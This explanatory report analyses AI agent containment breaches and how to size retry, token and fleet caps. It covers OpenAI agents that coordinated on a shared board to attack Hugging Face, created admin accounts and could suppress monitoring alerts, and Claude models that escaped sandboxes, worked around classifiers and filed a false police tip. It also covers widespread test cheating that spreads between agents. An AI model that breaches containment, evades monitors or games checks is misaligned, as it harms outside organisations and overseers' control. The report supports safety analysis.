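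Sharing can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. OpenAI's version of the grader never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the flags they already had. But the belief that those flags would fail spread through the shared board and kept hundreds of agents working on the attack. If the agents had been isolated, some might never have formed that belief. The model also leaves out the overhead of coordination. Agents used tokens to read messages, duplicated one another's work and sometimes blocked each other's access to the same servers.

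Another omission has the opposite effect. The model assumes that every worker tries, but the agents on the board also influenced one another's willingness to try. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then went ahead when a third agent posted permission and a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set, but no agent in the transcripts tried to alert a human.

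Finally, the model leaves out defenders. A larger group of agents gives defenders more chances to notice something, because small chances of setting off an alarm add up across the group, just as small chances of a breach do. Alarms went off on 27 June and again on 5 July, but OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the first and resumed testing two days after the second, before anyone responsible for the response had understood what the notes between agents meant. OpenAI did not detect the activity behind the Hugging Face attack until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion.

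### How much the sharing helped

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. OpenAI similarly writes that the agents became far more capable than any one of them by pooling work and computing power across separate evaluations.

The case is strongest for experiments that a lone agent cannot do at all. An agent that has submitted its answer can't study the grader afterwards, and one that crashes itself can't use what the crash revealed. Another agent has to receive the result, and giving a single run a larger budget doesn't change that.

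The evidence is weaker for the attack itself. One agent found both the credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's system, and another was the first to execute commands, so a few agents took the decisive steps. This fits the three-stage model, in which only one agent needs to discover each step, but one capable agent with enough time might also have found them all. On 9 July, two agents separately found a way from their containers into the surrounding virtual machine, so at least that step did not depend on sharing.

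Nobody settled the question by running the same agents with the same budgets but no board. The investigators acknowledge that they would need further experiments to tell how difficult some of the milestones were. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents had not achieved their main goal of finding a general way to fool the grader. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to determine how much of the coordination advanced the agents' goals and how much distracted from them.

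The agents' failure with the grader is little reassurance about containment, though, because a group can fail at its goal and still breach several barriers along the way, as these agents did when they broke into another company. The incident supports the direction of the effect predicted by the stage calculation more than its size. Agents reused stages that others had found, but the incident gives no estimate of r, the chance that one worker finds a stage, so it can't be used to calculate how likely the breach was.

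### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. It cut its research sandboxes off from the package service, moved them all into small virtual machines, and at first denied them any outbound network access. By 25 July it had halted all use and training of the research model behind most of the attack.

The longer-term changes make it harder for one discovery to give access to the whole system. High-risk code now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that different sandboxes share. These measures lower the chance of finding each stage in the calculation and make it harder for one worker to share what it finds.

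OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of a model's reasoning during evaluations and training that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Severe alerts page the staff on duty, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop evaluations by type of agent or task, and to shut runs down if nobody responds. It says the current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved that monitor after studying the incident, so the monitor may not do as well on an attack that looks different.

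OpenAI is also trying to make agents less willing to attempt a breach, by training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running a model with the software and standing instructions used in its products can make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

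Even a reduction that large leaves some risk when agents share their findings. If participation in the board had fallen by a factor of 100, 12 of the 1,200 agents would still have used it. In the three-stage model, 12 agents that share findings get through all three stages about 10% of the time, roughly eight times as often as 100 isolated agents.

OpenAI's published list of changes includes no new cap on the tokens an agent can use, the number of retries or the number of agents running at once, and no total budget across runs. A total budget would have limited the pool of work available to the board, although later runs would have needed very little of that budget for the material that agents reused on 19 July.

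On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs, and it doesn't show how many of the incidents involved agents working together.

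Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If agents can do that, the 30-minute rule for severe alerts may never apply.

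## Rare breaches across very many runs

The Hugging Face attack took hundreds of cooperating agents, but a single agent on an ordinary task can also do something nobody asked for. If a company runs agents millions of times, even a tiny chance per run means this will happen regularly.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several breaches. In some cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

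Only some of these actions are containment breaches. An agent breaches containment when it gets around the limits on its own tool, because it then reaches pages its environment was meant to block. Submitting a form on a public website may do harm, but it isn't a breach, because the site was already open to the agent.

One such form was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates it to 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. The police objected that the tip had taken two months to detect and report.

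Such delays matter because the runs continue in the meantime. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs a day and one run in 100,000 causes a breach. A breach then happens every ten days on average, so with a two-month delay, about six breaches would happen before anyone reacted to the first.

Claude's break-ins at real organisations during cybersecurity tests also took months to discover. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its first review began, but the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

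### What the published rates count

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model also tried to get past malfunctioning permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and prepared to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.001%.

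A completion normally means one response from the model, and an agent's run can contain hundreds of them. A million completions could come from 5,000 runs of 200 each. At a rate of 0.01%, about 100 of those completions contain the unwanted action. If each is in a different run, 2% of runs are affected. But an agent that starts working around a check may keep doing so, and if each affected run contains ten of these completions, only 0.2% of runs are affected.

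These rates also include failed tries. Another safeguard blocked several of the examples in the card, so the rates are closer to q, the chance that an agent tries, than to p, the chance of a breach. They cover Anthropic's internal traffic, including its evaluations, and customers may give the model different work.

Trends are also hard to detect from a ceiling. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Mythos Preview, lists the same "under 0.01%" for getting around restrictions. One model could do so ten times as often as the other with both rates still below that ceiling.

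The card reports one clear sandbox breach. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in the partner's sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then searched older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner classed the case as borderline and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rated the severity low, partly because the model had not hidden its actions or altered anything outside the test.

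One event gives only a rough estimate of p. If the partner ran 5,000 trials, the 95% interval is about one in 200,000 to one in 900. The count is also slightly uncertain, because elsewhere the card mentions "isolated cases" involving both the final model and a near-final version.

The choice of denominator can change the estimated rate even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found the four known incidents and no others as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, compared with about one per 47,000 in the first review, which found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts.

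Neither figure estimates the chance of a breach in the setting where the breaches happened. All four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests, while the wider search included training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. An estimate for that setting would count only runs like the misconfigured tests, and there were presumably far fewer of those.

### From a rate to a number of breaches

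If N independent runs each have a small chance p of a breach, the expected number of breaches is λ = Np, and the chance of exactly m breaches is close to the Poisson distribution:

e^(−λ) λ^m / m!

The same formula works for completions. A rate of 0.01% over a million completions gives λ = 100. The standard deviation is √λ, or 10, so the actual number of events would usually be between 80 and 120. The chance of no events is e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

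Now suppose an operator plans 10,000 runs and wants the chance of any breach to stay below 5%. That requires

1 − (1 − p)^10,000 ≤ 0.05

which gives p ≤ 0.0000051, or about five in a million. By the rule of three, supporting such a low p with 95% confidence takes about 3/0.0000051 clean test runs, or nearly 600,000.

| Accepted chance of any breach in 10,000 runs | Highest acceptable p, per million runs | Clean test runs needed |
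|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 | 43,000 |
| 10% | 10.5 | 284,000 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 584,000 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 2,980,000 |

The ratio of test runs to planned runs doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If ε is the accepted chance of a breach and the operator wants 95% confidence, the ratio is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 5%, an operator needs about 58 test runs without a breach for every real run it plans to make. Few operators could run that many tests, since most will make far more real runs than test runs. A single breach during testing would raise the requirement from 584,000 test runs to about 925,000.

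Testing q and s separately seems to take far fewer runs than testing p directly. If 300 agents told to escape all fail, then s, the chance that a try succeeds, is below about 1%. If 6,000 agents doing ordinary work never try to escape, then q, the chance that an agent tries, is below about 0.05%. Multiplying the two bounds puts p, the chance of a breach in a single run, at no more than five in a million after only 6,300 runs, although the chance that both bounds hold is closer to 90% than 95%.

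Multiplying the average q by the average s gives too low a figure for p if agents try more often where the barrier is weak. Suppose 1% of sandboxes have an obvious gap, and agents there try in 10% of runs and always succeed. In the other 99%, agents try once in 10,000 runs and never succeed. The average chance of trying, q, is then 0.11%, and the average chance of success, s, is 1%, which gives a product of 11 in a million. The true chance of a breach per run, p, is 1% × 10%, or 1,000 in a million, about 90 times as high. Agents do seem to use open gaps. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found no model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources, but it did find that models had used misconfigurations.

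### Why cheating is not the same as breaching

Tests of cheating are more common than tests of unprompted breaches, and cheating rates are high enough to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

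As in the hijacking tests, a low average can include one scenario with a high rate. A model that averages 0.8% might cheat in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24.

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. That counts as cheating because the agent met its target in a way that defeated the purpose. If it had permission to delete files there, it didn't breach containment. The test also counts crossing a forbidden boundary, so some of the runs may involve both cheating and a breach.

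An agent can also breach containment without cheating. In the four incidents with real organisations, Anthropic found that Claude kept trying to solve its assigned exercise throughout, and in some cases tried to end the task. It got into real systems because the test was connected to the internet.

The user reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* show the same distinction. Of 3,607 reports, 217 are labeled "reward hacking" and 237 "unauthorized access", and a report can have both labels. Nobody has verified the reports, and a rate can't be calculated from them without the total number of runs.

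Cheating may still be a warning sign. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers the argument that the habit carries over to higher-stakes settings. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to expect a higher q, but nobody has published a formula for converting one into the other, and the 0.8% can't be used as p in the calculations above.

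### Runs that share a flaw

The 584,000 clean runs in the table are enough only if the runs are independent, but a fleet's runs usually share their software, settings and model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an operator's standard sandbox has a gap, and that each run has a 10% chance of a breach if the gap exists and no chance otherwise. The average chance of a breach per run, p, is then 0.1%, so the expected number of breaches in 10,000 runs is ten, and the formula for independent runs makes at least one virtually certain. The actual chance of any breach is only 1%, but if the gap exists, there will be about 1,000 breaches.

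Shared flaws therefore make breaches less frequent but much larger. They also weaken the evidence from clean tests. If an operator makes 600,000 clean runs in 50 environments, it has still tested only 50 environments, and up to about 6% of all such environments could have a gap. Anthropic's four incidents fit this pattern, since one partner's misconfiguration led to all of them.

Agents that see one another's work can also copy behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The cheats fooled an automated check and weren't containment breaches. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an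 empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen nothing.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. As a rough model, suppose two new agents see each cheat and each copies it 44% of the time. One original cheat then leads to 0.88 direct copies on average, those lead to 0.88² more, and the total is

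1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … = 1/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3

If three new agents see each cheat, each cheat leads to an average of 1.32 direct copies and the sum has no limit, so cheating can keep spreading until it runs out of agents. A fleet whose agents read a shared record could have far more events than you would expect from its rate for isolated agents. Catching the first cheat may not stop the spread if its record stays visible.

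### Blocked tasks

Agents can also meet obstacles more or less often in real runs than in test runs. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found tasks that opened with a login screen but gave the model no login details. It then built a test with similar screens in other environments. Every production Claude model tried to guess a login in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 attempted a more serious attack on its container in about 20% of its runs. Anthropic partly blames the training, which had rewarded such guesses. It has since temporarily removed around half of its computer-use training environments because they encouraged cheating or made it possible.

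The 100% and "under 0.01%" figures come from the same system card. They count different behaviours, but they show how much a single obstacle can change what an agent does.

Suppose one run in 1,000 hits an obstacle, and the agent tries to break out in 20% of those runs but in only one in 100,000 of the others. The overall q is 0.021%, and about 95% of the attempts come from the runs that hit an obstacle. If a login service then fails and blocks half of the runs, the overall q rises to 10%, almost 500 times its normal level, although neither the model nor the sandbox has changed. An operator who had measured q only in an ordinary month would not have expected this rise.

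Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test with a high breach rate. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 35%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, the chance of at least one such run passes 50% on the third try. An operator who assumed a general rate of 0.01% for the model would have expected thousands of runs before the first breach.

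An impossible task can also lead a model to act outside its test environment. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests of cheating in cyber tasks, describes a task that a misconfiguration had made unsolvable. The model kept looking for a way to finish, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Across the tests, the share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs).

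### Events that monitors miss

Published rates count only the cases that a person or program noticed. AISI used a language model to look for cheating, which it defines as going outside the scope of a task or breaking an explicit rule. It checked the model against cases that people had found by hand, and treats the results as lower bounds because the model can miss some cases.

Closer reading of logs may reveal much more cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs for the Cybench challenges, but that percentage counts all logs, not just successful runs. In Kouremetis's audit, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved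 only 26.1% honestly, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating, some 50 times NIST's figure. Part of the difference may come from newer models or different test conditions rather than closer reading.

The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut Kouremetis's overall measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases a stricter prompt increased the cheating.

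If a monitor catches a share d of all breaches, the true rate is the observed rate divided by d. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety, because the upper bound on p rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If the monitor catches half of all breaches, the operator who needed 584,000 clean runs now needs nearly 1.2 million. As with the jailbreak graders, this assumes that the monitor misses breaches at random.

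Anthropic's first review missed the January incident because it never scanned that transcript. The wider search covered 481 million transcripts. Its first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 2.3 million for each known incident, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. If Claude wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would still have to check 92 false alarms alongside the four real incidents.

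That search looked for incidents as serious as the known ones, so "no other cases" in September did not rule out milder ones. Anthropic published the milder actions on government and other websites a month later. The Fable 5.1 card also mentions two further observations by outside partners but doesn't describe them, because Anthropic needs the partners' approval to do so. Anthropic considers both less concerning than the sandbox case.

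Anthropic acknowledges in the card that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught the sandbox case and other recent incidents. Its automated audit has limited coverage of very long runs and of agents working together. Anthropic also accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations, which it calls an inherent limitation of behavioural testing. Monitoring may also get harder, because Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected.

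Since August, Anthropic has also used a classifier that blocks an action during a run, ends the task and alerts a human if it detects an agent aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. A classifier that stopped 90% of breaches would let a fleet make ten times as many runs at the same risk. It would also shorten the delay in noticing incidents, which was two months for the false police tip and about seven months for the January incident.

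## Setting caps from the curves

Any limit on an agent's attempts depends on an estimate of how fast the chance of a breach grows with the number of attempts. This rate differed from case to case, and so did the cap that would have reduced that chance.

| Case | One attempt | Shape of the curve | Did attempts learn from one another? | Cap that would have mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | One answer or one agent run | Failures fall exponentially on one problem, often as a power law on average | No | Retries |
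| Jailbreaks | One message | Roughly a power law | No | Retries, counted over all requests |
| Container escapes | One run of up to 2.5 or 100 million tokens | Log-linear in tokens, flatter on hard tasks | No | Tokens per run |
| Long cyber runs | One run of up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns | Log-linear in tokens | No | Tokens per run |
| Hijacking with fixed attacks | One agent reading one planted text | Slower than the simple formula | No | Number of untrusted texts read |
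| Hijacking with a trained attacker | One agent reading one planted text | 91% of attempts succeeded in the hardest coding test | Yes, mostly before the test | None |
| Hugging Face attack | One agent's run at one task | Not measured | Yes, through a message board | Total across runs |
| Ordinary work at scale | One run | Nearly proportional to the number of runs | Rarely | Total across runs |

### From a tolerable risk to a number of attempts

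If attempts are independent, an operator can calculate a retry cap. The operator chooses e, the highest acceptable chance of a breach over the whole series, and takes an upper bound on p from tests. (The observed rate won't do, because it is often zero.) The cap is the largest k for which

1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ e

This is the same as (1 − p)^k ≥ 1 − e, or k ln(1 − p) ≥ ln(1 − e). Dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

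k ≤ ln(1 − e) / ln(1 − p)

When e and p are small, the right side is close to e/p.

Suppose the operator accepts a 1% chance of a breach and has seen 300 clean test runs. The 95% upper bound on p is just under 1%, and the formula gives 1.006, which rounds down to one attempt. With 30,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.01% and the cap is 100 attempts.

| Clean test runs | Attempts allowed at e = 1% | At e = 5% | At e = 10% |
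|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 51 | 105 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 513 | 1,055 |

The cap applies to total attempts across all identical sandboxes. With 30,000 clean runs in total and e = 1%, fifty identical sandboxes share 100 attempts, or two each.

A single breach in 300 test runs would raise the upper bound on p to about 1.6%, so at e = 1% the operator couldn't allow even one attempt. After repairing the flaw, a cautious operator would restart the count of clean runs, because the repair may have changed other parts of the system.

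The formula is conservative in treating p as if it were at the top of its plausible range. If every p from 0 to 1 had been equally likely before the tests, the chance of a breach in k more attempts after n clean ones would be k/(n + k + 1), and 300 clean runs would allow three attempts at e = 1%. But the formula doesn't account for differences between the tests and real use. If the test runs were shorter than the real ones, or the agent had fewer tools, the bound applies to conditions that were easier to defend against. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for its evaluations by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Tests for a cap should use at least that budget, or the full budget the agent will have in real use.

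Such tests are expensive. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, 30,000 clean runs cost $300,000, or $3,000 per attempt allowed at e = 1%.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing, which saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs on public benchmarks. But when an agent keeps failing, the estimate looks stable almost at once. AISI warns that early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, and the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. The clean runs in the table are still needed despite that precaution, because the bound on p depends on their number.

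### What one more attempt is worth

A low cap also costs useful work. To weigh the two, an operator can compare what one more attempt adds to each. If finishing a task is worth V and a breach costs C, another attempt is worthwhile as long as

V × (increase in the chance of finishing) > C × (increase in the chance of a breach)

The k-th attempt raises the chance of a breach by p(1 − p)^(k−1), which stays close to p as long as k × p is small. The gain in useful work from each extra attempt usually shrinks much sooner. For example, DeepSeek's older model resolved 15.9% of GitHub issues with one attempt, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The table's last column assumes, purely for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.01% chance of a breach.

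| Attempts at each issue | Gain per attempt | Issues resolved per breach |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9 points | 1,590 |
| Second to fifth | 3.4 points | about 340 |
| Sixth to 250th | 0.11 points | about 11 |

If the harm from one breach equals the benefit of 100 resolved issues, the first five attempts are worth making, but most later ones aren't. An operator who stops retrying an issue once it is resolved makes fewer late attempts, which roughly doubles the last figure but doesn't change the conclusion.

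Newer models need their own curves. Claude Fable 5's second and third attempts at repairing mobile apps solved nothing new, so a cap of one attempt would not have lowered its success rate. GPT-6 Astra's extra attempts at repairing games raised its success rate by 24 points, a gain the same cap would have prevented.

The comparison also applies to longer runs. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens to do an hour of human work and billions to do a week's. An operator whose agents do one-hour jobs can cap each run at several million tokens. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million. An operator can't use such a low cap for week-long jobs, because they take far more tokens than the attack.

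### Why the caps have to be set together

Each kind of cap leaves a gap that another has to cover.

| Cap | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run | Breaches that need many actions in one run | Restarts, and work carried over in saved files |
| Tokens or money per run | The amount of searching in one run | New sessions with fresh budgets |
| Retries per task | Fresh starts at one task | Other tasks, and very long runs |
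| Workers at one time | Attempts made before anybody can react | The number of attempts in the long run |
| Total across runs | All the searching that the operator pays for | Searches elsewhere, and reuse of earlier findings |

Modest caps on tokens, attempts and tasks can multiply to a large total. An operator who allows 2 million tokens per run, five attempts per task and 200 tasks has allowed 2 billion tokens, 20 times the largest budget for one run in the container tests. Halving the tokens per run wouldn't change that total if the software then attempted each task twice as many times.

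It is safer to set the total budget first and then divide it among tasks. By the earlier cost-per-success calculation, a total budget of B gives independent attempts at most a B/L chance of a breach, where L is the lowest average cost of a breach. If L is at least $10,000 and the acceptable chance of a breach, e, is 1%, all runs together can cost up to $100. At $2 per run, that allows 50 attempts, or ten for each of five tasks. To show that a breach costs at least $10,000 at a given run length, the operator would have to spend about $30,000 on tests of that length without a breach. Shorter runs might breach the sandbox more cheaply and would need separate tests.

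The cap on workers depends on how fast people respond. OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to dismiss a severe alert. In that time, 100 workers making ten-minute attempts complete 300 attempts, and five workers complete 15. If p is 0.1%, the chance of a breach during the half hour is 26% with 100 workers and 1.5% with five. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut runs down automatically. If the shutdown took one minute, 100 workers would complete about ten more attempts, and the chance of a breach would fall to 1%.

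### The precedent of login limits

Websites have faced the same problem for decades, because anyone can keep guessing passwords at a login page. SP 800-63B, NIST's login standard, allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one authenticator (such as a password or a code generator) on one account. The service must then disable the authenticator until its owner links it to the account again.

NIST explains the number using a six-digit code. A hundred guesses at one of a million codes succeed about 0.01% of the time, and setting e = 0.01% and p = one in a million in the cap formula gives k = 100. The standard balances that risk against the trouble of recovering a locked account, much as an operator has to balance breaches against lost work. The designers of a login code know p exactly because a machine picks the code at random, but an operator doesn't have that knowledge of a sandbox's flaws.

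The rules for fingerprint and face recognition adjust the limit on tries to the strength of the barrier. A system must wrongly accept a stranger no more than once in 10,000 tries. After five failures it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new try, and after 50 it must switch that method off. Systems that can also detect fakes may allow ten failures before the delays start and 100 before the switch-off. If tries were independent, the chance of wrongly accepting a stranger would be about 0.5% over 50 tries and 1% over 100. The delays also stretch the last 45 of the 50 tries over at least 22 minutes.

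Resetting the count weakens these limits. NIST recommends clearing earlier failures when the owner logs in successfully. Suppose the owner logs in once a day and an attacker makes 99 guesses between logins. The attacker never reaches the limit, but makes about 36,000 guesses in a year and has a 3.5% chance of guessing a six-digit code. A retry counter for agents has the same weakness if it resets to zero whenever a task succeeds.

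Passwords are far easier to guess than random codes because many people choose the same ones. Bonneau's *The science of guessing* (2012) analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users in scrambled form. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of them. Against ten guesses, the passwords were as hard to guess as a code with about 550 (2^9.1) equally likely values. Ten guesses at one account therefore succeed about 1.8% of the time, and the last nine together add less than the first.

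This is why an attacker does better by spreading guesses over many accounts. One guess at each of ten accounts has a 10% chance of opening at least one, compared with 1.8% for ten guesses at a single account. One guess at every account in the Yahoo data would have opened about 750,000, and no account would have recorded more than one failure. Bonneau calls a large number of accounts an important resource for an attacker. A large number of sandboxes is the same kind of resource for an agent, so attempts need a limit across all sandboxes as well as within each one.

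### How fixed caps fail

Calculating a retry cap from independent tests means assuming that the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. A cap of 100 attempts allows a 1% chance of a breach if p stays at 0.01%. If agents leave notes and p doubles after every ten attempts, that chance is 65%, and the cap would have to be 33 to keep it at 1%. To calculate that cap, the operator would need to know how fast p grows, which tests that start each run afresh can't measure.

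The notes can be unintentional. On 19 July, a model at OpenAI reused a leftover secret key, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An attempt counter for that test would have started at zero, even though much of the work was already done.

#### Practice that nobody counts

Login limits apply only to guesses made through the login page. Someone who steals a database of scrambled passwords can test guesses on their own computer without a limit. *The science of password guessing* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2012), Bonneau's summary of his work, puts the difficulty of opening half of the accounts this way at 15 to 25 bits, or about 16,000 to 17 million guesses per account. A computer can often make that many guesses quickly.

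Attackers of AI agents can practise in a similar way. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the second part of the January 2025 hijacking test. American and British government testers developed new attacks on one group of tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces that the testers hadn't used to develop them. After such practice, an attacker limited to one attempt still has an 81% chance of success.

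AISI demonstrated the problem in a two-week exercise, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, in which staff had several frontier models attack a staging copy of its own research platform. The copy was completely separate from the live platform and held no real data, but it had the same defences. The attacking agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher shouldn't see.

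One model found a way to reach other users' data and workloads for under £150 in tokens. That is roughly the price of 20 of AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs, and the whole project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. The attack chained five independent steps and needed no action by the victim. AISI's engineers could follow it but found it unintuitive, and they doubt a routine review would have uncovered it.

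AISI found the flaw on the copy, but the findings also applied to the live platform. An attacker who had worked out all five steps on a copy might have needed only one attempt on the real system, which any retry cap would allow. An outsider would have needed both a copy and a researcher's level of access. An agent that works inside a company may already have that access, and if it can build a replica of its own sandbox, it can practise there. The case doesn't provide a value for p, because AISI doesn't report how many runs failed.

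#### New identities and new models

A limit on each account, key or session caps the total number of attempts only if the operator also controls how many of them exist. If each identity gets 100 attempts at p = 0.01%, one identity has a 1% chance of a breach, but 50 identities together have a 39% chance. Agents may create the identities themselves. When OpenAI cleaned up after the Hugging Face attack, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A counter stored on a system that the agents administer does not limit them, since they can reset it or open another account.

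A stronger model can make a cap obsolete without any change to the sandbox. If p rises tenfold, the cap for the same risk falls to a tenth, for example from 100 attempts to ten. A fixed compute cap also becomes less strict in effect as models improve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute when it runs to reach the same score. A compute cap that just contained an old model could therefore be about 25 times too generous for a successor trained with ten times the compute. The estimate is an average over tasks, and larger models gain more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks, which probably include most breaches.

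The token budget used in testing also affects how quickly a cap appears to go out of date. AISI had estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the length of cyber task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. With 50 million tokens, the trend is about 60% steeper for models released over the past year. An operator who retests only with small budgets will therefore underestimate this growth and retest too rarely.

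### Defences that don't depend on counting

The most direct response is to remove the flaw. If one known route has a 0.09% chance of success per attempt and all unknown routes together have 0.01%, closing the known one cuts p to a tenth and allows ten times as many attempts for the same overall risk. The unknown routes remain, and finding them takes skilled people as well as tokens. In the cloud exercise, asking a model to review the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of those flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and sorting the reports took senior engineers so long that this became the most labour-intensive method. Running agents against the copy took more preparation but gave more conclusive results.

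Stronger isolation lowers p for routes that nobody has found yet. If two barriers each let through 1% of attempts and fail independently, together they let through 0.01%, which raises the cap at e = 1% from one attempt to 100. OpenAI now argues for several independent controls for each security objective because it assumes that agents may find new flaws in any one of them. The five-step attack at AISI is a reason not to rely on the number of layers alone. Layers also protect much less against workers that share findings, as the three-stage calculation showed.

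#### Clearing what earlier runs left behind

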